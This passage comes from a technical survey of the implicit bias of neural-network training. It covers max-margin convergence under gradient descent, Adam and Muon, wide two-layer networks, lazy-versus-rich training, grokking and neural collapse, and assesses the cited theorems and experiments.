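The margin problem, however, is defined for the network's *homogenisation*, the limit of f(rθ)/r^M as r goes to infinity. For the example above, this limit is v·σ(Wx), without the residual connection. Bias terms above the first layer also disappear in the limit. The theorem thus describes a late stage at which the residual connections no longer matter for the margin. At that stage, the remaining error in the margin shrinks like (log t)^(−1/M). For M = 10, this factor is still 0.77 at t = 1,000,000, so it is doubtful that any deep residual network comes near that stage in practice.

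Cai and colleagues also describe earlier work by Kunin and colleagues on *quasi-homogeneous* networks, in which different groups of weights have different degrees. For example, in the network v σ(w₂ σ(w₁x) + b), multiplying v, w₁ and w₂ by c and b by c² multiplies the output by c³. Cai and colleagues say this approach does not cover many common activation functions.

### Adam, Muon and other optimisers

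As with linear classifiers, the optimiser determines which norm defines the margin. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that steepest descent in any norm, run with infinitesimal steps on a homogeneous network, leads to KKT points of the margin problem for that norm. Euclidean steepest descent is gradient flow, so Lyu and Li's theorem is a special case. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for *mirror flow*, in which the gradient acts on a transformed copy of the weights. The proof covers transformations that come from homogeneous functions of degree 2 or more, but its main assumption fails for the hyperbolic entropy.

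Adam and Muon use momentum, so their steps do not exactly follow the current gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that momentum makes no difference in the limit if the learning rate decays fast enough but its sum over all steps is still infinite. Adam without its constant ε then maximises the ℓ∞ margin in the KKT sense, and Muon maximises the margin defined by the largest spectral norm of any layer. In practice people often use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for everything else. The margin is then defined by the larger of two quantities, the largest spectral norm times the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's, and the largest absolute entry among the remaining weights. The ratio of the two learning rates therefore affects which margin training maximises, as it did for the intercept of a last layer.

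The result for the last layer also holds here, because restricting these KKT conditions to the last layer again leaves a convex problem on the limiting features. The last layer becomes the ℓ∞ max-margin separator of those features with Adam, and their Euclidean max-margin separator with Muon and a single output.

How fast the learning rate must decay depends on the network's depth. Adam moves each weight at about the speed of the learning rate, so if the rate is t^α, the weights grow like t^(1+α) and the outputs of an L-layer network grow like t^(L(1+α)). The gradient changes little over the recent steps that Adam averages only if the outputs grow more slowly than t, so α must be less than 1/L − 1. This bound is 0 for a linear classifier, −1/2 for two layers and −2/3 for three, and Gronich and Vardi's assumption on the learning rate agrees with it.

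This estimate can be extended heuristically to a constant learning rate. Above the bound, Adam's average of squared gradients, s, cannot shrink faster than its decay factor allows, so the outputs grow at most in proportion to t and the weights at most like t^(1/L). Adam's ratio m/√s must then shrink like t^(1/L − 1 − α). If the squares of this ratio have a finite sum, the early gradients permanently dominate s, and Adam enters the rescaled regime described for the last layer. This happens for α > 1/L − 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 for a linear classifier, as in Gronich and Vardi's other paper, *Watch Your Step*, but 0 for two layers and −1/6 for three. By this estimate, a network with three or more layers and a constant learning rate is in that regime.

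The theorem mostly doesn't cover ReLU networks, because Gronich and Vardi assume that the output is smooth in the weights, as it is with the squared ReLU. Their proof also works for ReLU if each gate eventually stays on or stays off at each training point, but in their ReLU runs the gates appeared to keep switching.

In one experiment, two-layer networks learned to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images, training until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Each optimiser ended with the largest or nearly the largest value of the margin that the theory assigns to it, and the pattern was the same for ReLU and squared ReLU. Adam had a smaller ℓ∞ margin than sign gradient descent with momentum, the simpler method that Adam resembles in the limit.

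The theorem also assumes that the weights converge in direction. As evidence, Gronich and Vardi report that in the second half of every run the weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the final weights. This is weaker support than it looks, because their learning rate decays like t^(−0.8), so the steps of the second half lengthen the total path by only about 15%. If the norm of the weights at the halfway point is about equal to the length of the path up to then, the cosine similarity would stay near 0.99 even if all later movement were perpendicular to those weights.

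## A very wide two-layer network: output layer alone or both layers

With two hidden units, the running example could end in a poor solution because no unit started near the directions that the best solution needs. A very wide network with random initial weights has units close to every direction. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, used this to work out which classifier gradient descent reaches when it trains only the output layer and when it trains both layers. Both are max-margin classifiers, but their margins are defined with different norms.

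### Two norms for the same functions

Let the hidden weight vectors point in random directions η, uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. With infinitely many units, the network computes an average over all directions:

f(x) = average over η of g(η) σ(η·x)

where g(η) is the output weight of the unit that points along η. Many choices of g can give the same f, and each norm takes the cheapest:

- The *RKHS norm* of f is the smallest possible value of √(average of g(η)²). RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that a kernel method searches.
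- The *variation norm* of f is the smallest possible value of the average of |g(η)|. Here g may also pile a finite total weight onto single directions.

If only the output layer is trained, the hidden units are fixed features. By the linear theorem, gradient descent favours a small sum of squared output weights, which becomes the squared RKHS norm in the infinite-width limit. The kernel k(x, x′) is the average of σ(η·x) σ(η·x′) over the hidden weights η.

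If both layers train, a unit with hidden weights w and output weight v contributes to the network's output in proportion to ‖w‖|v|. As in the gated networks above, keeping all the weights small keeps the sum of these products small. This sum is the variation norm.

The difference matters when a few directions are enough to solve a task. Suppose a total weight of 1 is spread evenly over a fraction p of the units. The average of |g| is 1 whatever p is, but the root mean square of g is 1/√p. In two dimensions, one sixth of all directions lie within 30 degrees of a given one, so using only those units gives a root mean square of about 2.4. In 15 dimensions the fraction is about 7 in a million, and the root mean square is about 370. The RKHS norm therefore heavily penalizes concentrating weight on a few directions, while the variation norm adds no penalty for it.

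A single ReLU unit is the extreme case, with a variation norm of 1 and an infinite RKHS norm. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the infinite norm to the unit's kink, since a function needs at least d/2 derivatives, where d is the input dimension, to have a finite RKHS norm.

For the running example, with x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1, and no bias terms, both problems have exact solutions:

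| | Output layer only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Norm needed for output 1 on both points | 2.73 (RKHS) | 1.94 (variation) |
| Units with non-zero output weight | 92% of all directions | two directions, along x₁ and x₂ |
| Output at (0, 1) | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Output at (0, −1) | 0.40 | 0 |

The two norms are in different units, so the first row can't be used to rank the classifiers. The right-hand column shows the solution with one unit per point, which the two-unit network reached only from some initializations.

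### The theorem for both layers

Under Chizat and Bach's Theorem 3, gradient flow on both layers converges to a function with the largest possible margin for the variation norm. This limit is a global optimum, whereas Lyu and Li's result for finite homogeneous networks guarantees only a KKT point.

The proof follows how fast units grow. Let pₙ be point n's share of the gradient. A unit pointing along θ, where θ includes both its hidden and output weights, has the score

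J(θ) = Σₙ pₙ yₙ φ(θ, xₙ)

where φ(θ, x) is the output of that unit alone. If we measure time so that the gradient doesn't vanish with the loss, the squared size of the unit grows exponentially at a rate proportional to J(θ). This is why a unit along x₁ eventually overtakes a vertical one in the running example. In the end the directions with the highest score hold all of the network's weight, relative to the total. Meanwhile, as in the linear case, only the points with the smallest output keep a share of the gradient. These two facts are the optimality conditions of the variation-norm problem, which is convex, so the limit solves it.

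The argument rests on several assumptions:

- **Infinite width.** For finite networks, the margin approaches the maximum as the width and the training time both go to infinity, in either order. The theorem doesn't give a width that is enough.
- **A spread-out start.** The initial units must cover every direction, as a Gaussian initialisation does. If all of them start with identical weights, they stay identical, and training can't find a solution that needs two directions.
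- **Convergence.** The distribution of weight over directions must converge, and so must the shares pₙ. Nobody has proved this in general. Ji and Telgarsky's proof of convergence in direction is for networks with finitely many weights.
- **Smoothness.** The output must be differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that doesn't change abruptly. The squared ReLU qualifies but the ReLU doesn't.

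The loss must also have an exponential tail, and the network must be able to fit any labels on the training inputs. ReLU and squared-ReLU networks can do this if the inputs are distinct.

Chizat and Bach have a partial result for the ReLU itself. It replaces the training set with a continuous distribution of inputs, fixes a particular initialisation and adds a technical condition that they call "arguably too strong". Newer work on related models also assumes convergence. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) covers a wider class that includes a single attention layer, but its conclusion is still about a candidate limit of the flow.

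The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Chizat and Bach prove one for a simpler case, in which every unit keeps its initial direction and training changes only its size. With suitable step sizes, the best margin found in t steps is within about log t/√t of the largest margin those directions allow. But a network with fixed directions may need exponentially many units in the input dimension to match functions that a few units with well-chosen directions can compute. Training the directions too avoids this exponential growth, but makes the running time hard to analyse.

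### The experiment

Chizat and Bach compared training only the output layer with training both layers, using a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units. The first two coordinates of each input fell in one of nine small disks on a three-by-three grid, and each disk had a random label. All other coordinates were uniform noise, so the label depended only on the first two, whatever the input dimension.

In experiments with two input dimensions, no noise and four random training sets, training only the output layer gave smooth decision boundaries. Training both layers gave boundaries made of straight segments with corners, as expected from a function built out of a few ReLU units.

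They then measured test error, averaged over 20 runs, while varying the sample size in 15 dimensions and while varying the dimension with 256 training examples. Training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer, but its error still depended on the dimension. They attribute this dependence to the input vectors getting longer as noise coordinates are added.

The data suit the variation norm almost perfectly, so the experiment shows that the predicted advantage is real when a task has a few relevant directions, but not how often real tasks have them. Chizat and Bach's generalisation bounds follow the same pattern. If R is the largest input norm and Δ is the distance between the classes in the best r-dimensional projection, the bound for training both layers grows like (R/Δ) to a power slightly above (r + 3)/2. For training the output layer alone, they can prove this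 bound only with r equal to the full input dimension. In their 15-dimensional task, the power is about 2.5 for both layers and about 9 for the output layer alone.

Neither bound is very informative about the experiment. R/Δ is about 15 there, so even with the unknown constant set to 1, the bound for training both layers on 256 examples is about 59, whereas an error rate can't exceed 1. A weaker upper bound for the kernel classifier also doesn't prove that the classifier performs worse. To support that claim, Chizat and Bach rely on the measurements and on an example by Wei and colleagues, in which the variation norm improves the guarantee by a factor of d.

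### The lazy regime

Training every layer doesn't always change the features much. Take a homogeneous network of degree L whose starting weights have scale α and whose initial output is zero, for instance because the last layer starts at zero or because pairs of units cancel. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is of order α^(L−1). To change the output by 10, the weights need to move only about 10/α^(L−1), which is 10/α^L of their length. With two layers and α = 100, this is one part in a thousand.

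Over such a short distance the network is almost linear in its weights:

f(x) ≈ ∇f(θ₀; x)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting point. The gradient ∇f(θ₀; x), which is the effective input for all layers at once, plays the part of a fixed feature vector. Training in this state is called the *lazy regime*, and the kernel that these features define is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to the linearised network, so its limit is the max-margin classifier for the tangent kernel. This kernel is richer than the one for the output layer alone, because every layer contributes gradients, but it is equally fixed by the random start.

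Extreme width can also produce the lazy regime, depending on how the network is scaled. If the sum over m hidden units has a factor of 1/√m, each weight barely moves during training when m is large. With Chizat and Bach's factor of 1/m, the units move a substantial distance, so their infinitely wide network can still learn features.

### Why the lazy regime ends

Under an exponential-tailed loss, the outputs never stop growing. To reach an output of q, the weights move by a fraction of about q/α^L of their length. The linear approximation should therefore fail once q is comparable to α^L, when the loss is about exp(−α^L).

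Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) proved this threshold for diagonal linear networks with L layers in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*. As α and the training time both go to infinity, the classifier has the largest Euclidean margin if log(1/loss) grows more slowly than α^L, as in the lazy regime. If the two grow in proportion, the classifier minimises a penalty between the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute values of its weights. If log(1/loss) grows faster, it minimises the sum of absolute values. The last two results also require the support vectors to stay the same during the transition. In simulations where they changed, training left the predicted path.

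One training point at (2, 1) with label +1 makes the scale of the threshold visible. Use a two-layer diagonal network f(x) = Σᵢ (aᵢ² − bᵢ²) xᵢ with every weight starting at α, and train it by gradient flow on the exponential loss. The predictor moves along

β = 2α² (sinh 2z, sinh z)

where z increases from zero. It starts in the lazy direction (2, 1) and turns towards the sparse direction (1, 0). The table gives the training loss at three stages of the turn:

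| Starting weight α | Turned by 1 degree | Halfway to (1, 0) | Within 2 degrees of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷²³ |
| 10 | 10⁻¹³⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵³⁶ | 10⁻⁷²²⁹⁴ |

The exponent grows in proportion to α². Starting from α = 0.1, the network gets much of the way to the sparse solution before it has fitted the point confidently, while from α = 10 the turn toward that solution would be undetectable in any ordinary training run. Moroshko and colleagues report similar figures for a dataset of three points. With α = 100, the network visibly departed from the lazy solution only at a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰, and even with α = 1, it came close to the sparse limit only at about 10⁻⁴³⁴. With more layers, the loss does not have to be as small. They conclude that at realistic scales and losses, networks fall between the two limits, where the theory is weakest.

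Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that the lazy picture cannot hold for all time in ReLU networks of any finite width. If the tangent kernel stayed close to its infinite-width value, its smallest eigenvalue on the training points would stay above zero. The loss would then go to zero, the outputs would go to infinity, and so would the kernel, which contradicts the assumption.

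Yu and colleagues guarantee only a tiny amount of movement, λ/(2n²), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on the n training points. For 1,000 points, that is half a millionth of λ. Their experiments show larger changes. When they trained a four-layer network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs to tell odd from even MNIST digits, the kernel values kept growing at the three inputs they tracked. They leave open whether the kernel goes to infinity, and how fast.

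Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, identified two changes that keep a wide network lazy however long it trains. One is a penalty on the distance between the weights and their starting values, and the other is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability. Either change gives the loss a finite minimiser, so the outputs stop growing. The linearised network then approximates the full network at all times, with an error that shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the width.

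On the same MNIST task, a penalty of 0.01 kept the kernel almost constant. With label smoothing alone, the kernel moved noticeably from its initial value before settling, and Plenk and colleagues attribute this movement to insufficient width. Neither method leads to a max-margin classifier, because the outputs stay finite.

### Weight decay and sudden generalisation

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values, and it ends the lazy regime much sooner than the loss alone would. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analysed homogeneous networks with weights of large initial scale α and a small decay λ. Early in training, the weights keep nearly the same direction while their scale shrinks like α exp(−λt). At t = (log α)/λ the scale has fallen to about 1, and small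 changes to the weights can no longer fit the data.

As α goes to infinity, the switch becomes short compared with the training time before it. For any small constant c, the network is the max-margin classifier for its tangent features at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ. At some time between (log α)/λ and (1 + c)(log α)/λ, its direction is close to a KKT point of the full margin problem. If the early classifier generalises badly and the late one generalises well, the switch produces grokking.

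Lyu and colleagues reproduced the delayed jump in test accuracy with a two-layer ReLU network that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of all pairs of numbers. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the theory's unit of time, 1/λ, is 5 million steps, which is the right order of magnitude. Larger starting weights and weaker decay both delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised perfectly eventually, but the improvement was gradual.

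Another experiment used a diagonal linear network, for which both margins are known. The network had 100,000 input coordinates and was trained on 256 examples whose labels depended on only three coordinates. The Euclidean max-margin classifier needs a number of examples proportional to the dimension, while the classifier with the smallest sum of absolute weights needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. Test accuracy rose to 100% when training switched from the first classifier to the second. The starting weights had a norm of 128, but there were 200,000 of them, so each was only about 0.29. "Large" initialisation therefore need not mean that any single weight is large.

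The late classifier is sometimes worse than the early one. When the labels came from a dense linear rule with a large Euclidean margin, the same kind of network's test accuracy first reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%. Lyu and colleagues call this *misgrokking*. A feature-learning limit helps if the task has the sparse structure that its norm favours, as Chizat and Bach's two-coordinate task did.

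Their proof gives stronger support for the change of classifier than for the change in accuracy. It assumes smooth activations, so it doesn't cover the ReLU network in the addition experiment. It also shows only that the late solution is a KKT point, while the sample-size advantage applies to the global optimum. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) accordingly lists an end-to-end proof of grokking through a lazy-to-rich transition as an open problem. Training is usually called *rich* when it changes the features.

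### Recent work on the transition

The timing of the switch also holds in a second setting. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds a switch from a lazy to a sparse solution at about 2(log α)/λ in regression, where the squared loss has a finite minimiser. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) argues that the switch requires weight decay in regression. In classification, the growing outputs can cause the switch without weight decay, but it comes much later and is less sharp.

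Researchers still dispute whether weight decay is the main cause of grokking. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) treats it as the driver of feature learning, while *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues that delayed generalisation can persist without it, and that regularisation determines whether a given test accuracy is attainable. The strongest evidence for the lazy-to-rich account is probably an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, described in the spectral paper. By varying how lazy the network was, they could induce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, MNIST and modular addition.

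A late jump in accuracy doesn't prove that the features changed. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites work in which generalisation arrives late even though the features are fixed.

Starting with small weights avoids the lazy phase but can slow training. Setting all weights to zero gives a stationary point of any homogeneous network with two or more layers, so training can linger nearby before the loss begins to fall. In regression with diagonal networks, this delay grows like log(1/α), where α is the scale of the starting weights, and the network then learns the relevant coordinates one by one. Smaller starting weights gave better generalisation on sparse problems but slower convergence. In classification, *The Accuracy Well* (2026) reports that at very small scales accuracy rises quickly, drops significantly and recovers only much later. An early fall in accuracy in such a run is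 therefore not a reliable sign that training has failed.

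## Image classifiers trained long past zero error

In an ordinary image classifier every layer trains, the gates switch, and the features change from step to step. For homogeneous ReLU networks under gradient flow, the KKT conditions still imply that the last layer is the max-margin separator of the limiting features. But they don't describe those features, and the logarithmic convergence rates suggest that a real network may stop far short of the limit. We therefore need measurements of which features a network learns and how close it gets to the limit.

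### A CIFAR-10 run of 4,000 epochs

Soudry and colleagues published their theorem with measurements from a convolutional network. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a constant learning rate and no regularisation.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
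|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Much of this resembles how a linear classifier behaves on separable data. The norm of the last layer grows roughly with the logarithm of time, and the validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls. If correctly classified images contribute little to the validation loss, the average loss on a misclassified image rose from about 4 to about 13.

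The training loss fits the prediction for fixed features less well. Soudry and colleagues describe it as falling approximately like 1/t, as it would in the long run with fixed features, but between epochs 50 and 4,000 it fell by a factor of about 3,300 while time grew by a factor of 80, which is closer to 1/t². Some of the drop comes from early epochs, when the network still misclassified training images, but the loss also fell more than threefold between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when 1/t would only have halved it. The earlier layers probably helped, since features that grow or move apart also lower the loss.

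None of these numbers measures the margin. The validation loss would also rise if the weights grew along a direction that misclassifies some validation images but doesn't have the largest margin. Validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9% between epochs 400 and 4,000, a smaller change than its 0.7-point rise between epochs 100 and 200. In a single run, such a small gain could come from a slowly growing margin or from chance.

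### Comparing the last layer with an SVM

A more direct test is to fit an SVM to a trained network's features and compare its decision boundary with that of the network's own last layer. Li, Ding and Gao (2018), in *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, did this for networks trained without weight decay or dropout. They gave the last hidden layer only two units so they could plot the features and both boundaries in a plane.

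A residual network trained on two MNIST digits and a DenseNet (another convolutional design) trained on two CIFAR-10 classes both ended with boundaries nearly parallel to the SVM's. Resetting the digit network's last layer and retraining it on the frozen features also gave a nearly parallel boundary, but it was further from the SVM's than the boundary from training the whole network.

After 1,000 epochs on ten classes of clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, the training loss hovered around 0.0006, and the two sets of boundaries agreed in one part of the plane but not around a class that lay among three others. Slow convergence of the last layer, or features that were still moving, is a more likely explanation than the local minimum that Li, Ding and Gao suggest. For given features, the loss of the last layer is convex, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. Ten classes also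 crowd each other in a plane, which makes their margins small and convergence slow.

The two-class results are weaker evidence than they look, because Li, Ding and Gao judged the agreement from plots, and because an SVM, a regularised logistic regression and the difference of class means all point in nearly the same direction when the two classes form compact clusters. They also state a theorem that the last layer of any network converges to the SVM direction if the loss goes to zero. In the proof, they assert without justification that the features vary little enough late in training. The earlier example of features that grow in proportion to time shows why this needs an argument.

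Lyu and Li measured the normalised margin itself, for all the weights together. In their MNIST experiment described earlier, training at a constant learning rate reached only about 15% of the accelerated run's margin, and even the accelerated run may not have been close to the maximum. They also measured how far one must move an image to change its predicted class. Longer training noticeably increased this distance on both training and test images, so the extra margin was useful for more than lowering the loss.

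### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets and kept going after the training error had reached zero. They found that the features developed a regular pattern, which they called *neural collapse*, and tracked its four parts separately. In the table, a class mean is the average feature vector of a class minus the average over all classes, and K is the number of classes.

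| Property | Limit | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, variability collapse | all training images of a class have the same features | spread within classes, relative to the spread of the class means |
| NC2, simplex | class means have equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(K−1) with each other | variation in lengths and cosines, and the average gap between the cosines and −1/(K−1) |
| NC3, self-duality | each class's last-layer weights are parallel to its mean | distance between the weight matrix and the matrix of class means, each rescaled to norm 1 |
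| NC4, nearest class mean | the network picks the class with the closest mean | share of test images on which the network and this rule disagree |

The arrangement in NC2 is a *simplex equiangular tight frame*. Two class means point in opposite directions, three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. This arrangement makes the smallest angle between any two of the K vectors as large as possible.

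### The max-margin separator of collapsed features

If the features have collapsed as in NC1 and NC2, one can work out the max-margin last layer by hand. Suppose that every image of class k has the feature vector m_k, that the m_k all have length r and form a simplex, and that they add up to zero. The K-class SVM minimises Σ‖w_k‖² subject to

(w_k − w_j)·m_k ≥ 1 for every k and every j ≠ k.

There are K(K−1) constraints. Add them all up. Because the m_k sum to zero, the left side reduces to K Σ w_k·m_k, so

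Σ w_k·m_k ≥ K − 1.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most r√K · √(Σ‖w_k‖²). Hence Σ‖w_k‖² is at least (K−1)²/(Kr²), with equality only if w_k = c·m_k for every class, where c = (K−1)/(Kr²). These weights give every constraint the value 1, so they are the unique solution, and every training image is a support vector. The solution satisfies NC3 because each w_k is the same multiple of m_k.

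NC4 follows from expanding a distance. The squared distance from a feature vector h to m_k is ‖h‖² − 2h·m_k + r². Only the middle term depends on k, so the class with the nearest mean has the largest m_k·h and also the largest output w_k·h.

Papyan and colleagues used this connection to derive NC3 and NC4 from NC1 and NC2 for a max-margin last layer. The derivation doesn't explain why the features collapse. On collapsed features, minimising the cross-entropy loss plus any L2 penalty also gives w_k proportional to m_k, because the simplex is symmetric across classes. Measuring NC3 therefore can't distinguish a max-margin last layer from a regularised one. The distinction matters because Papyan and colleagues used weight decay, so their last layers would not be expected to grow to infinity along the SVM direction.

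### Collapse without weight decay

For the max-margin theory to hold, collapse must appear without a penalty, and in practice it appears only weakly. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) gives the best evidence on this point because it reports a direct test. In one set of experiments, ResNet9, a small residual network, was trained on Fashion-MNIST without weight decay. All runs fitted the training set perfectly within 40 epochs. Training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 brought the network closer to collapse, but it was still considerably further away than the best run with weight decay was after 200 epochs.

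The logarithmic rates could explain this, because weight decay shrinks the starting weights exponentially fast. The paper acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out eventual collapse.

With weight decay, too, a network need not collapse as it fits the data. For the squared loss, *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the training loss and the within-class spread converge on different time scales. Hill and colleagues, as described earlier, found no steady approach to collapse in fine-tuned networks. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that real features, both in deep networks and in the visual cortex, do not support the collapse hypothesis at all. Much of this disagreement is probably about degree, since within-class spread can shrink a great deal and still be far from zero.

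### Features as free variables

Why would training push features towards a simplex in the first place? The *unconstrained features model* answers this in a simplified setting. It drops the layers below the last and treats the feature vector of every training image as a set of free parameters, which gradient descent trains jointly with the last layer. The loss is then

L(W, H) = the sum over all images of the cross-entropy loss on W h

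where W is the last layer and H collects the feature vectors h. This is a two-layer linear network with K outputs, in which every image has an input coordinate of its own.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, analysed this model without any penalty, for K classes with n images each. Since the output is a product of two trained matrices, the model is homogeneous of degree 2. Lyu and Li's theorem therefore applies once the loss is below log 2, and the weights and features move towards the direction of a KKT point of

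minimise ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·h ≥ 1 for every image h of class k and every j ≠ k.

Ji and colleagues prove that the smallest margin q over all images satisfies

q ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(K−1)√n)

with equality only for neural collapse with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖. The proof can follow the same lines as the SVM calculation above. Adding up the margins of all images over all wrong classes gives a total of at least nK(K−1)q. The same total equals K times the sum of (w_k − w̄)·h over all images, where w̄ is the average of the w_k, and Cauchy-Schwarz bounds this by K√n‖W‖‖H‖.

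The bound holds with equality only if all images of a class have the same features (NC1), those features are parallel to w_k (NC3), and w̄ is zero. All the margins must also be equal, which forces the w_k to have equal lengths and equal angles between them (NC2).

The problem is not convex, so a KKT point could be a poor solution. For example, suppose there are four classes with one image each, and the class vectors w_k lie at the corners of a square, each equal to its feature vector. The margin is then 1/8 of the total squared norm, while the tetrahedron gives 1/6. If all weights and features start in the plane of the square, they stay in it, so gradient flow cannot reach the tetrahedron.

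Ji and colleagues show that every such point is a saddle, meaning that some small change improves the solution. Here that change is a step out of the plane, so training from a generic starting point should avoid these saddles. Unlike general ReLU networks, the unconstrained features model therefore has a margin problem whose only stable solution is the global optimum.

### More layers on top of the features

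That guarantee breaks down with depth. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, put L weight matrices on top of the free features instead of one, still without ReLUs or a penalty. The logits, the K scores that the network gives each image, are then

Z = W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁ H.

The margin problem now minimises the sum of the squared norms of all L + 1 factors. Garrod and colleagues prove that collapse is no longer the global optimum when L = 2 with at least six classes, or when L ≥ 3 with at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training may still end there.

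The cause is how norms multiply. By the balancing argument from deep linear networks, all factors approach the same norm and the same non-zero singular values. With one image per class and each factor rescaled to norm 1, each factor in a collapsed network has K − 1 equal singular values of 1/√(K−1). Multiplying L + 1 such factors gives logits of norm (K−1)^(−L/2). If the factors instead have rank r and equal non-zero singular values, the norm is r^(−L/2).

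For ten classes and L = 3, collapse gives 9^(−3/2) = 1/27, or about 0.037. A network of rank 5 gives 5^(−3/2), or about 0.089, so its logits are 2.4 times as large as the collapsed network's at the same weight norms.

Larger logits don't help if the classes are too close together, so the arrangement matters as well. Rank 5 has room for ten classes in five opposite pairs, each pair on its own axis perpendicular to the others. The smallest angle between two classes is then 90 degrees instead of 96. The margin is 1/50, compared with 1/81 for collapse. At the other extreme, ten classes can sit at the corners of a regular decagon in a plane, only 36 degrees apart. The margins of these two arrangements, divided by that of collapse, change with L as follows:

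| Weight matrices on top of the features, L | Five opposite pairs (rank 5) | Decagon (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 150 |

With a single matrix, collapse has the largest margin, as Ji and colleagues proved. The pairs have a larger margin than collapse from L = 2, and the decagon has the largest of the three from L = 5. For an even number of classes, opposite pairs start to have a larger margin than collapse at the same values of K and L as in the theorem. In the limit of infinite depth, Garrod and colleagues prove that the regular polygon is the best arrangement within a broad class of solutions. A shallow model would also learn this arrangement if its features had only two dimensions, so depth acts like a narrow layer even when every layer is wide.

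The winning solution has the larger margin relative to the norm of the weights, but it separates the classes by smaller angles, which makes it worse for classifying new images. The extra margin comes from larger logits, which lower the training loss without changing any prediction. A max-margin theorem for all the weights together therefore doesn't guarantee well-separated features.

### Why collapse is still common

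Researchers often see collapse even though low-rank solutions have larger margins. Garrod and colleagues studied the course of training as well as its endpoint. For a special starting point that keeps the singular vectors of all the matrices fixed, they reduced training to equations for the singular values a_i of the logits. While these are small, each grows at a rate of about a_i^(2L/(L+1)). With L = 3 the exponent is 3/2, so a singular value twice as large as another grows about 1.4 times as fast relative to its size. Early differences therefore widen, and the logits move towards low rank before the network has learned much.

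Greater width counteracts this. With small random starting weights, the first change in the logits points along the simplex as the width goes to infinity, so all K − 1 singular values start out nearly equal and depth has little difference to amplify. By the time the logits are large, the network is close to collapse, which is stable at that scale.

Garrod and colleagues tested both effects on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer residual network) that ended in a fully connected ReLU head. They measured the *effective rank* of the average logits, a smooth version of the rank. With a one-layer head, the effective rank was close to 9, as collapse predicts for ten classes. It fell as the head got deeper, more strongly on MNIST, and generally rose as the head got wider. Both trends match the linear model even though the head contained ReLUs.

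Across 45 of the MNIST networks, those with lower effective rank tended to generalise worse. These networks also differed in depth and width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Garrod and colleagues also suspect that residual connections favour collapse, because most of the networks in the 2020 study had them and VGG, the one without them, showed the weakest collapse.

### From free features to real networks

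The unconstrained features model leaves out the inputs and lets each feature vector move independently. In a real network, one set of shared weights produces all the features, so images that look alike tend to get similar features, and changing one image's features changes those of others. Training a real network also keeps the norm of its weights small, whereas the model uses the norm of the features in place of the norm of the weights that produce them.

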